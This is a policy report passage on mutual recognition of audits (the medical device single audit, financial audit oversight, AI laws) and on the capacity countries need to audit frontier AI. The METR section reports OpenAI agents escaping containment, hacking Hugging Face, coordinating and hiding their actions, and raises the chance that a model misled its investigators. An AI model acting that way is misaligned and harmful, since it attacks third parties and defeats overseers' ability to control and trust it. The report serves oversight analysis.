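B bases an equivalence decision on a formal review of A's whole system, including who licenses auditors, how often they are inspected and what happens to those who do poor work. If B concludes that the system achieves the same result as its own, it can rely on every auditor in that system without examining each one. B can also attach conditions or an expiry date to the decision.

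In a mutual recognition agreement, each country accepts audits done under the other's system. Countries can sign such an agreement years before anyone relies on it. The EU and the United States agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories, but the United States did not finish assessing the EU's national inspectorates until July 2019.

Accreditation networks connect the bodies that check certifiers. The International Accreditation Forum and its sister organisation for laboratories built the largest ones. Teams from several countries visit each member, watch it at work and decide whether the others can trust its accreditations. A network can cover far more countries than a treaty, but its members are accreditation bodies, so it does not oblige any government to accept a certificate. It could help ISO/IEC 42001 certificates gain acceptance abroad, but it would not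 fix their weaknesses.

The strongest form is a joint audit programme, in which several regulators choose and supervise the auditors together and one audit covers all their rules.

| Form | What country B accepts | What B has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse of evidence | Logs, test results and notes | The records, which B's own auditor can check |
| One-sided acceptance | Reports or certificates from A | A's auditors and supervisor, often without a close look |
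| Equivalence decision | The work of all auditors under A's system | A's supervisor, after a formal review |
| Mutual recognition agreement | The same, with A accepting B's audits in return | A's supervisor, usually with exchanges of information |
| Accreditation network | Certificates from any accredited certifier, if B's government agrees | The other members' reviews of each accreditation body |
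| Joint audit programme | One report that covers B's own rules | Auditors that B helps to choose and supervise |

The ranking is approximate, because a network may supervise its members more closely than two governments do under a treaty, even though the treaty has more legal force.

### One audit for five medical device regulators

Regulators from Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States run the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) as equal partners. They tested it from 2014 to 2016 and opened the full programme in January 2017. A manufacturer hires a recognised audit firm, which sends its report to the participating regulators.

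The common criteria come from ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management at medical device makers, and each country adds its own requirements. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Medical Device Single Audit Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) describes a fixed sequence of audit tasks, each of which refers to the relevant ISO clauses and any matching national rules. For example, an auditor can examine a company's complaint-handling procedure once and then compare it with each country's rules on reporting injuries. The auditor applies only the rules of countries where the manufacturer sells or plans to sell.

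The auditor grades each failure from 1 to 5 and fills in a standard report form, so every regulator gets the same report in the same format. A full audit takes place every third year, with a shorter one in each of the two years between. In general, the single audit may not take longer than the separate audits and inspections would have taken together.

The five regulators also supervise the audit firms jointly. They assess a firm's head office against ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certification bodies, and against extra requirements for medical devices. Before recognising the firm, they watch it carry out three audits. The government assessors may not help the auditors or give them information, and they judge only the firm's work, not the manufacturer. Assessments continue every year in a four-year cycle. A single recognition decision counts in all five countries, so a firm has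 to know the rules of all five.

This joint supervision matters because the manufacturer chooses and pays the auditor and gets advance notice of routine audits. Frontier AI developers would probably want the same terms.

The audit firm decides whether the manufacturer gets a certificate. Each regulator then makes its own decisions about the manufacturer and has kept some inspections for itself.

| Country | How its regulator uses the audit | What it keeps for itself |
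|---|---|---|
| Australia | As part of the evidence for allowing a device onto the market | The decision on the device; it ignores audits that did not cover Australian rules |
| Brazil | In place of its own factory inspection for higher-risk devices | A new inspection of any manufacturer that failed Brazil's last one |
| Canada | As a condition for licensing all but the lowest-risk devices | The licence decision |
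| Japan | To waive a site visit or replace many of the required documents | Visits when a report raises doubts, and to sites that use human or animal tissue |
| United States | In place of routine inspections | Inspections after a complaint or violation, and those tied to approval of the highest-risk devices |

The United States also inspects manufacturers of devices that contain drugs, because the shared audit does not cover American drug rules. A frontier AI programme would need similar exclusions. For example, a regulator might accept a foreign report on a developer's routine testing but investigate for itself after a model has attacked a local hospital's network.

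### What the single audit has achieved

The pilot's results were mixed. According to FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) Final Pilot Report* (2017), 88% of the 108 reports in one random sample met the programme's requirements for content and format. In another sample, the regulators of every country except Canada, which relies on certificates, read 61 reports that covered all five countries' rules and judged whether they could base decisions on them. All four could use 36 of the reports (59%), below the target of more than 80%.

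Individually, three of the four met the target. Many of the unusable reports also became usable after the audit firm supplied more information, and the partners later made the report form more specific. But even though the pilot began with agreed criteria, a common form and carefully chosen auditors, two in five reports left at least one regulator without what it needed.

The partners also dropped a plan to test whether different regulators reached consistent conclusions from the same report. They decided that this was impossible because each regulator judged the report against different rules. Five regulators in a joint programme can therefore receive the same evidence and still reach different verdicts. A shared AI audit would likewise not give regulators a single "safe" or "unsafe" verdict.

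By the end of 2016 only 161 manufacturing sites had joined, about half the target. Health Canada then announced in its *Notice* (2017) that from 1 January 2019 it would accept only certificates from the joint programme, which made participation compulsory for manufacturers selling in Canada. Ishibashi (2026), in *Using MDSAP in reliance*, counted 7,357 participating sites and 31,426 audits between January 2018 and May 2025. The timing suggests that Canada's requirement brought in more companies than the prospect of fewer inspections had.

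Ishibashi also reported a 2024 Japanese survey in which 85% of respondents had been able to reduce on-site audits and 67.5% saw a cost benefit. Those percentages could come from as few as 40 companies, and companies that had gained nothing may already have left. The figures also measure the burden on companies, not whether devices became safer.

The FDA now gets information about foreign factories from the programme. At the workshop where Ishibashi spoke, Kimberly Lewandowski-Walker of the FDA reported that 37% of the device lines imported into the United States in 2025 came from participants. When a whistleblower complains about a participant, the FDA can ask the audit firm to look into specific points. It can also use a later audit to confirm that a company has fixed some of the faults listed in a warning letter.

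Eight more regulators, including those of Israel, Kenya, Malaysia and South Korea, use the reports as "affiliate members". They must report every year on how they use them, but they take no part in the programme's decisions, according to Bouchra (2026). South Korea checks its own requirements separately. It waives the site visit unless the audit found a grade 5 failure or at least two grade 4 failures. In 2025 it received 54 reports or certificates and waived the first site visit in 40 cases. Two audit firms now offer a combined visit, examining the common ISO requirements once and adding days for the Korean ones.

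This lets a small country take part in the programme without joining the council that runs it, and the country can seek more influence later. MedTech Europe's *Call to manufacturers* (2026) reports that Britain and South Korea have expressed interest in joining the council. The shared part of the audit can also grow. MedDeviceGuide explains that the 2026 version of the audit method drops its references to the old American quality rule because the United States has aligned its rule with ISO 13485.

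### Foreign auditors of company accounts

Financial audits have a longer history of recognition disputes, and here the EU and the United States took different approaches.

Under EU law, an auditor from outside the EU who audits a company listed on an EU stock market must normally register with a national authority and accept its inspections. The authority can waive these duties if the European Commission has found the oversight system in the auditor's home country equivalent to the EU's and that country offers the same treatment in return. In 2011 the Commission found the systems of several countries equivalent, including Australia, China and Japan. It recognised the American system only for a limited period, which it later extended.

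Passing audit files to a foreign regulator requires a separate decision by the Commission that the regulator is "adequate", which depends partly on whether it can keep the files confidential. The EU can therefore trust a country to supervise its own auditors and still refuse to send it the files. Governments that share AI audits will need to decide these two questions separately, since a regulator could supervise auditors well but fail to protect model secrets.

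The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, itself inspects foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States, often together with the local regulator. Its rules allow it to rely on the local regulator's work to an extent that depends on that regulator's independence and rigour. It has inspected firms in more than 50 jurisdictions, but for years China did not let it inspect freely.

The dispute escalated after Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed in April 2020 that staff had invented about $310 million in sales. That December, Congress passed a law requiring the Securities and Exchange Commission to ban trading in a company's shares if American inspectors could not examine its auditor for three years in a row. China objected that the audit papers could contain state secrets, and Chinese law restricted sending them abroad. In December 2021 the PCAOB formally found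 that it could not fully inspect auditors in mainland China or Hong Kong.

The two sides reached an agreement in August 2022. It let the PCAOB choose which firms and audits to inspect, read complete, unredacted files and interview staff. Its inspectors could read papers containing some kinds of sensitive information but not take them away. They spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn and examined eight audits by two firms. In December the PCAOB withdrew its finding, and the threat of a trading ban receded.

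In seven of the eight audits, the inspectors found faults so serious that they thought the auditor had lacked enough evidence for its opinion. Inspectors tend to pick risky audits, so this does not mean that seven in eight Chinese audits were bad. The auditors had been working to American standards, and the Commission had accepted China's oversight system more than a decade earlier, yet these faults came to light only when the inspectors read the files.

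China gave way because its companies wanted American investors. A country that wants to see the records of a frontier audit conducted abroad will need something comparable to offer or withhold, such as access to its market. The United States, China and the EU have that kind of leverage, but a small country acting alone probably doesn't.

### Studies of inspection and of shared standards

Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, used these refusals as a natural experiment. Among auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, he compared those from countries that allowed PCAOB inspections with those from countries that refused them. Auditors who could face an inspection warned more often that a client might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' internal controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. He found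 no such differences before the inspections began.

That earlier similarity makes it less likely that countries which admitted inspectors had better auditors all along, but other changes at the same time could still explain the result. The measures are also indirect, since a warning about a client's survival can be wrong. Still, the result fits the idea that auditors work more carefully when an outsider may read the file.

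Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017) found that audit quality also improved for foreign companies that were not listed in the United States but used an auditor whom the PCAOB inspects. This suggests that a country without its own inspectorate for AI audits could gain something by requiring developers to use an auditor that a strict regulator elsewhere inspects.

Research on trade has examined how much a shared standard achieves. *No Double Standards* (Schmidt and Steingress, 2022) compares trade in products before and after countries harmonised the standards for them, using a database that records when one country's product standard is equivalent to another's. It finds that trade increased after harmonisation, partly because existing exporters sold more.

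Chen and Mattoo (2008), in *Regionalism in Standards*, found that harmonising standards increased trade between the participating countries but could reduce exports from other countries, especially where the common standard was stricter than the old one. Mutual recognition agreements promoted trade more evenly, unless they covered only goods made in the participating countries.

The figures in these studies would not carry over to frontier AI, because the studies are of goods and a developer needs no new factory line to sell its model abroad. The warning about outsiders might still apply. A group of large countries could agree on an expensive audit that their own developers can afford, and a smaller developer elsewhere would have had no part in the decision.

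### What AI laws allow so far

Article 39 of the EU's AI Act lets assessment bodies from outside the EU do the work of "notified bodies", the organisations that certify some high-risk AI systems. To qualify, a body must come from a country that has an agreement with the EU, and it must meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. Those requirements include independence, competence and confidentiality.

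Article 39 depends on mutual recognition. The EU has agreements on product testing with several countries, but these generally list the product sectors they cover and would need to be extended to AI. Even then, the article would do little for frontier audits, because developers of many high-risk systems may assess themselves and general-purpose models don't need a certificate.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models makes it easier to reuse evidence, because it does not require external model tests to be done by European evaluators. A developer could give the EU's AI Office a test report that an American or British evaluator wrote for another regulator, if the report covers the risks in the code and the right version of the model.

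SB 813, California's law on designating independent verification organizations (IVOs) to assess AI systems for safety, has a clause on reusing audits. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, the state agency must avoid duplicate compliance work as far as practicable. It can do this by accepting "reports, assessments, audits, or assurance engagements" written for substantially similar requirements, if they also satisfy California's.

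The clause refers only to the requirements "of this section", which covers how an auditor becomes an IVO. Read literally, it lets an auditor use earlier work when applying to become one. It does not commit California to accepting a foreign audit of a developer, and the law does not require any developer to have an audit.

Mondaq reads the clause more generously, as a saving for organisations that have already paid for audits under the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or SOC 2, an American type of report on a service company's controls. It cautions that these audits don't automatically count as equivalent and that somebody has to do a gap analysis. The statute doesn't use that term but requires something similar, because earlier work counts only if it meets California's own requirements.

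Suppose an auditor with European accreditation to certify AI management systems applies to become an IVO. A gap analysis would mean checking its European accreditation file for evidence that it meets each of California's criteria.

| California's criterion | What the European file might contain | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Independence from the assessed company | Proof that the auditor does not advise companies it certifies | A check for management ties to affiliates |
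| No payment that depends on the result | Standard contracts | None, if the contracts say so clearly |
| Enough technical expertise | Staff records showing knowledge of AI management systems | Evidence that somebody can test a model |
| Ability to assess risks and choose suitable measurements | Probably very little | A description of test methods, perhaps with examples |

The European accreditation would save the auditor much of the paperwork on independence. It would help far less in showing that the auditor can assess dangerous capabilities, which is what California most needs to know. A reuse rule should also set a deadline for the agency to answer. Otherwise an applicant could spend longer arguing about the old documents than producing new ones would have taken.

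### OpenAI's proposal for common measurements

OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September 2026, proposes a mechanism for complementary national and international standards, along with common measurements and incident reporting. National AI safety institutes and other technical bodies would work on shared benchmarks and risk assessments through existing networks that include Britain, Japan, India and France, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*. The standards could cover how to measure a model's capabilities, how people oversee automated AI research and how serious an incident must be before a company reports it.

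OpenAI wants the United States to lead the work on global standards for frontier AI and warns that differing national rules could fragment evaluations and reporting, according to Mint's *OpenAI seeks US-led framework for global frontier AI standards*. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports that the company has also asked Congress for national requirements that include testing standards and independent assessments.

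Common measurements would help most with reusing evidence. If two countries agree on how many attempts a model gets at each hacking exercise and which tools it may use, an auditor in one country can use results from the other without repeating every run. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI calling for "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". Such definitions could have helped the Australian, Brazilian, Japanese and American device regulators, who disagreed before their pilot about which reports were good enough.

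However, benchmarks cannot show whether a particular auditor is trustworthy, so a regulator still needs somebody to check that the auditor ran the test properly and reported all the results. OpenAI also proposes that the standards should not automatically create requirements for licensing, pre-release review or approval. A government could therefore adopt the measurements and leave audits voluntary. That may make international agreement easier, but countries with compulsory audits would have fewer foreign reports to recognise. OpenAI would benefit from having fewer different rules to follow, which is a good reason for governments to define adequate evidence themselves, though not a reason to reject the idea.

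### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international organisation certify jurisdictions. Each government would continue to regulate and inspect its own developers. The organisation would check whether the government's rules and enforcement met agreed minimum standards.

Participating states would enforce certification by banning imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also stop exporting specialised chips and other AI inputs to those jurisdictions. Developers there would then have reason to press their governments for better regulation.

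This arrangement has precedents, such as in aviation, where governments supervise the airlines and the International Civil Aviation Organization audits how governments supervise air safety. An advantage for AI is that international assessors could do most of their work without access to a model's weights or the details of its dangerous capabilities. They would examine the regulator's staff, powers and case files, and perhaps accompany it on an inspection, much as medical device regulators watch audit firms at work.

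A scheme that certifies whole countries depends heavily on those that host the leading developers. If the organisation refused to certify the United States, other members would have to either ban a large share of the world's AI products or ignore their own rule. They would probably try to avoid the choice, for example by delaying the decision. Customs officers would also struggle to establish which AI system had helped to design an imported product, such as a washing machine. And a country's certificate is weak evidence about the quality of an individual audit, as the faults in Chinese audit files showed after the EU's equivalence decision.

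In July 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a related incentive: a US-led forum that would make AI technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Trager and colleagues' proposal uses market access to pressure governments, and Altman's also offers access to the technology. American companies control much of that technology, so other governments might see joining his forum more as a condition of getting it than as an agreement among equals.

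### One shared audit or five separate ones

For a rough calculation of the stakes, suppose a developer sells in five jurisdictions and a full audit costs $1 million, about what Brundage and colleagues estimate for AAL-2. Suppose also that 80% of the work is the same everywhere, such as arranging secure access, checking logs, running tests and interviewing staff. The other 20% concerns national rules, for example on reporting incidents. Joint supervision of the auditors adds $300,000.

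| Arrangement | Common work | National work | Joint supervision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate audits | $4.0 million | $1.0 million | None | $5.0 million |
| One shared audit with five national supplements | $0.8 million | $1.0 million | $0.3 million | $2.1 million |
| The same, but one regulator rejects the report and orders a full audit | $1.6 million | $1.2 million | $0.3 million | $3.1 million |
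| One shared audit with supplements, plus a second team that repeats the common work | $1.6 million | $1.0 million | $0.3 million | $2.9 million |

The shared audit saves $2.9 million. It remains cheaper if two of the five regulators reject the report and order their own audits, but not if three do. The saving also depends on how much the national rules have in common. If 60% of each audit concerned national rules, the shared arrangement would cost $3.7 million and save only $1.3 million.

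Saving specialists' time probably matters more than saving money. If a full audit takes 30 months of specialist time, five separate audits take 150 months, while the shared audit with its supplements takes 54. The specialists this frees could audit another developer.

The option in the last row of the table is worth considering. For $800,000 more than the basic shared audit, regulators would get two independent examinations of the common part and still spend far less than on five separate audits. The second team should choose its own tests, because repeating the first team's tests will catch careless work but not a bad method.

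### Secrets and shared mistakes

A foreign regulator can rely on an audit report only as far as it can see the evidence. Developers will want to hide trade secrets, and nobody should publish a record of how a model carried out a successful attack. SB 813 has a sensible rule for an IVO's annual report. The IVO may redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as that is safe, and keep the original for five years. If audit reports followed the same rule, a foreign regulator would at least know what kind of evidence was missing and could ask to read it under supervision.

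Export controls could prevent an audit team from several countries from sharing evidence. American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. The team might therefore need a licence before all its members could read, say, detailed records of a model's help with a chemical weapon. A licence can take months, longer than some findings about a frontier model stay valid. Regulators should find out which records need a licence before they choose the team.

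National security poses a harder problem, because the government that holds the secret also decides who may see it. If an American agency finds that a model can hack into power stations, it may classify the result and tell only close allies. Another country's regulator would then have to either accept the conclusion without seeing the evidence or test the model itself. The viewing arrangement for Chinese audit papers might work for some records, but China agreed to it under the threat of losing access to American investors, and few governments could put such pressure on the United States.

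Recognition also spreads an auditor's mistakes to the other jurisdictions that rely on the audit. Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company, secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. A German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, had approved its quality system, which allowed the company to sell the implants throughout the EU. The company knew in advance when the auditors would visit and hid the silicone from them. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had received the implants. The FDA had done its own inspection of the factory in 2000 because the company sold a different implant, filled with salt water, in the United States. It found serious manufacturing faults and sent a warning letter.

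Suppose each audit team has a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw in a frontier model's safeguards. If five countries rely on one team, there is a 20% chance that all five miss it. Adding a second team provides most of the benefit of extra audits, reducing the chance to 4% if the teams' mistakes are independent. Five separate audits would reduce it to 0.03% on the same assumption, but that figure is too optimistic because auditors who follow the same standard tend to overlook the same things.

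The five regulators also need a way to correct mistakes. The contract could require the auditor to notify all of them within five days of learning that a report was wrong, and each regulator could keep the power to inspect without notice. They should also decide beforehand whether a withdrawn report loses its effect everywhere at once. Without such a rule, a developer could keep selling in four countries using an audit that the fifth had rejected.

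## What a jurisdiction needs in order to apply a standard

A country with no frontier developer can adopt a good audit standard and accept foreign reports, but it still needs people, computers and legal powers to apply the standard. Somebody there has to judge whether an auditor ran enough hacking exercises, ask for the records if a report leaves that unclear, and restrict a model if the records look bad.

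### The parts of local capacity

People who can test frontier models are the scarcest resource a jurisdiction needs to apply a standard. A hacking test alone needs someone who knows how attackers work, someone who can build the tools the model will use, and someone who can tell a real difference in scores from chance. A biology test needs a different team. Jefferson Public Radio describes guidelines by Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology and his colleagues that add experts in privacy, mental health, bias and physical safety.

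Computing power costs much more for long tests than for short ones. Suppose a tester gives a model ten attempts at each of 40 hacking exercises. If each attempt uses $5 of computing, the test costs $2,000. If each attempt runs for days and uses $500, the test costs $200,000. A country doesn't need a data centre because it can buy the computing power through the developer's ordinary online service, but the developer can then see which tests the country runs. When a developer publishes a model for download, testers can run it on rented chips and keep the tests private.

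Secure access means access to the model versions that matter for the audit, often before release and with the safety filters off. Testers will also produce records of successful attacks, which would be useful to a thief. A developer can reasonably ask for vetted staff and protected computers before granting this access, so a country without them may get only the version available to every customer.

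A supervisor without legal power to demand information sees only what the developer chooses to show. The developer may also have no office in the country. The EU's AI Act generally requires foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, so that the authorities have someone to send requests to. A small country could copy that clause at almost no cost.

Auditors with no ties to developers are hard to find anywhere, because frontier AI auditing is barely a profession yet and many qualified people have worked for a developer. California assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators feel they have to be careful so that companies will let them back in. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares this with bond ratings before the 2008 crash, when bond sellers could shop around for the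 rating they wanted. She suggests that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea Anthropic has endorsed.

Finally, a country needs a supervisor that can judge the auditors' work. If nobody on the supervisor's staff can tell a good hacking test from a weak one, its licences show only that the auditors completed the paperwork.

A gap in one of these parts can make the others useless. For example, skilled testers achieve little if the developer can refuse them access, and a power to demand records is of little use without people who can understand them.

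### What METR's investigation cost

The largest public example of the resources this work requires comes from an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* reports that the agents collaborated, left notes for each other and tried to hide what they had done. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, investigated the incident.

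TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), which draws on reporting by TIME, puts the cost of the investigation at roughly $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models. The investigators used one of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the records of about 1,200 agents and the more than 70,000 messages they had exchanged. The work took six days instead of the planned two, at about $67,000 a day excluding salaries.

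Without AI, one person spending two minutes on each message would have needed about 2,300 hours for the messages alone, which is more than a year of full-time work. A team of ten would have needed almost six weeks, and might have finished after the developer had replaced the model.

Few public bodies could pay for such an inquiry often. The American government's testing centre gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's funding, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). One inquiry at this price would take 4% of the American centre's budget. A small country with $2 million a year for AI testing would spend a fifth of it on one inquiry.

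OpenAI, the company under investigation, covered a large cost of METR's inquiry by supplying the credits free. Its own model did much of the reading, and a version of that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators could not rule out that the model had lied to them or deliberately misled them. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the report for METR, called the effort a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI.

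This does not prove that the findings were wrong, and there is no sign that OpenAI used the credits to influence them. But an investigator whose inquiry takes three times as long as planned may have to ask the company for more credits, and the company could refuse. A public fund that buys the computing would remove the investigator's dependence on the company, even if developers had to pay into the fund.

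Public money would not make the model's reading trustworthy. Investigators could check for careless errors by having people reread a random sample. If the model misread 0.5% of the messages, a sample of 500 would include at least one of the misread ones 92% of the time. But a deliberate deception might involve only ten crucial messages, and the same sample would include at least one of those only about 7% of the time. A second model from another company would be a better check, although OpenAI might object to sending its logs to a competitor. Investigators could avoid that problem by running an openly available model on their own computers, if one were good enough.

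### Auditing standards on paper and in practice

Financial auditing provides the best evidence of what happens when countries borrow a standard without all these parts. The International Federation of Accountants, the accountancy profession's worldwide body, counts around 130 jurisdictions that use the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs) in full or in part.

That number is less informative than it seems. The federation defines adoption as the decision to use the standards and the legal steps that follow, and treats implementation, such as training and translation, separately. Its category of partial adoption can include a country that uses an outdated version or applies the standards only to some audits. Much of the information also comes from the federation's member bodies, which have committed to promoting the standards and would like to appear successful.

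Since around 2000, World Bank staff have reviewed accounting and auditing practice in dozens of countries. They compare national rules with the international ones, interview auditors, regulators and banks, and read a sample of published accounts to see whether companies and auditors followed the rules. *Implementation of International Accounting and Auditing Standards* (Hegarty, Gielen and Barros, 2004) draws together the early reviews. It reports that some countries had given international standards legal force but lacked the trained people and enforcement to make them work.

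These reviews have limits too. Each covers a single point in time, many are now old, and governments had to agree to take part. A sample of accounts also shows only part of what an auditor did. Still, reviewers learn more about practice from reading accounts than from reading the law.

In *Adoption of International Standards on Auditing (ISA)*, Boolaky and Soobaroyen (2017) compared the extent of commitment to the ISAs in 89 countries with national characteristics. The significant predictors of commitment included regulatory enforcement, the protection of minority shareholders, education, the level of democracy, foreign ownership of companies and foreign aid.

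The last two suggest that some governments adopt partly to reassure outsiders who bring money. Such a government gets much of the benefit when it announces the adoption, and has less reason to pay for inspectors afterwards. The study can't prove this, because it compares countries without tracking how each one changes over time, and many of the characteristics occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. It also measures official commitment to the standards, not the quality of the audits.

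Inspection results measure audit quality more directly. The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators surveys its members each year on their inspections of the largest audit networks. In 2014, 47% of the inspected audits of listed companies had at least one significant fault. In recent years the figure has been between about a quarter and a third. As in the Chinese cases, the samples lean towards risky audits, and a fault in the auditor's work does not mean that the accounts were wrong. Still, inspectors found serious faults in many audits by big firms, even in countries with active regulators and under standards that accountants had refined for decades.

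AI auditors will start with much less training and practice. The number of countries that adopt an AI audit standard would therefore be weak evidence that frontier audits work. It would be more useful to know how many audit files each country's supervisor had opened and what it found in them.

### Whether borrowing saves experts or weakens them

Governments with few specialists are told to borrow a standard so that those specialists can do more useful work than drafting. They are also told to write at least part of it themselves, because officials who only borrow a standard will never be able to question it.

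The saving can be large. Suppose a country has eight specialists, and drafting a standard would occupy four of them for 18 months, or 72 months of work in total. If six developers each have one audit a year, and a specialist takes a month to review each audit file thoroughly, the time saved would cover every review for 12 years.

The worry about depending on a foreign publisher is also sound. Staff who have never tested a model's hacking ability may see nothing wrong with a borrowed rule that gives the model one attempt at each exercise, and would keep the rule until the publisher changed it. People who have debated how many attempts to allow know the reasons for the limit and are more likely to notice when those reasons no longer apply.

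Experience in accounting suggests that borrowing standards need not have this effect. Australia and New Zealand mostly adopt the international standards, but their experts stay involved through national boards that study the drafts and object when something does not suit local law. The danger is greater where a government adopts the text and then treats the job as done.

A small state without a leading frontier developer can contribute to evaluation methods as well as use them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute, for example, helps develop evaluation tools and common best practices. According to CNA, Josephine Teo, the minister responsible, said that international cooperation on AI safety had to be backed by practical work.

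On balance, borrowing is the better choice for a country with few specialists if it spends some of the saved time on keeping them competent. In a fifth of the 72 months, or about 14, the staff could repeat some of the standard's tests on a real model, comment on the publisher's next draft and publish a list of requirements they think are wrong. A country with only one or two specialists would have to share even this work with others.

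### Britain's testers and their lack of legal powers

Britain has the opposite problem, with strong technical capacity but almost no legal power. Its AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, according to a parliamentary answer by the minister Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that all of them were fixed before OpenAI released the model.

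The institute does this work by invitation. *Guardrails for growth*, a report published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, points out that the institute is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that it will see a model before release or learn of an incident, or that any action will follow when it and a company disagree about safety. The report lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of statutory powers to access models and of independent verification of developers' claims.

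Events in September had already shown that the arrangement was fragile. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving the institute access. The institute's director told the committee's chair that no organisation outside the United States had received the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

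The institute regained access in October, with no change in its skills since September. The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes Kanishka Narayan, by then AI minister, as confirming that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

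The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, a new regulator, separate from the institute, could require independent verification, pause high-risk training and prohibit a model's release. Ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept, and the institute would supply the technical evidence.

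In July the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights pointed out in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that British regulators cannot test AI systems before release or stop a release that poses unacceptable risks.

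A good reason to keep the testing institute separate from the regulator is that developers may speak more openly to scientists who cannot fine them. But the two bodies would compete for the same few qualified people, and a regulator without enough of them could not check what the institute told it. Regular staff exchanges would help, as would a legal duty on the institute to answer the regulator's questions by a deadline.

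A statute would only partly have solved the problem in September. Britain could make early access a condition of selling a model there. But if the American government told a company to withhold the model, the company would face conflicting demands and might release it later in Britain, or not at all. The committee notes that most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. The power would be weakest over a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory in California.

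### Pooling capacity among countries without frontier laboratories

If Britain has trouble getting access on its own, most countries will have more. On 21 September 2026 a group of governments issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which Norway's prime minister and Finland's president had initiated. It calls on companies to develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks. It also calls on governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents, and on United Nations members to explore creating an institution that could set standards and enable verification.

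The statement calls on governments and regional organisations to ensure that countries in all regions have "access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". This wording implies that a country can have access to evaluation without building all of it itself.

The 22 leaders who signed the statement at the launch came from the European Commission and 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list. The statement is not binding and does not create a testing regime.

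France did join a smaller group in November, when it backed the Paris call with Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten AI companies also support the call. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) argues that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. BetaKit reports that the companies agreed to give early warnings and to shut systems down when something goes wrong. The American and Chinese governments again did not sign.

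David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, told Jefferson Public Radio that mid-sized countries and California could combine their economic influence to persuade the largest companies. That is plausible, since a developer can ignore one small market more easily than 20. But O'Shaughnessy thinks an international framework will be very hard to create until the United States has one at home. Events in September support his view, since a request from Washington was enough to interrupt Britain's access.

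Governments can pool technical work more easily than influence. Eleven jurisdictions had set up AI safety institutes or similar bodies by mid-2026, according to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* on the OECD's AI website. The ten-member network that issued the guidance on third-party evaluators began in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding mission statement describes the members as technical organisations (reproduced in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). Five of the ten members, counting the EU as one, had a leader who signed the September statement at its launch.

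Members of the network have run joint tests, in which several institutes examine the same models with an agreed method and compare the results. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 this way in 2024. A later exercise led by Singapore tested models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. Another, in 2025, tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking.

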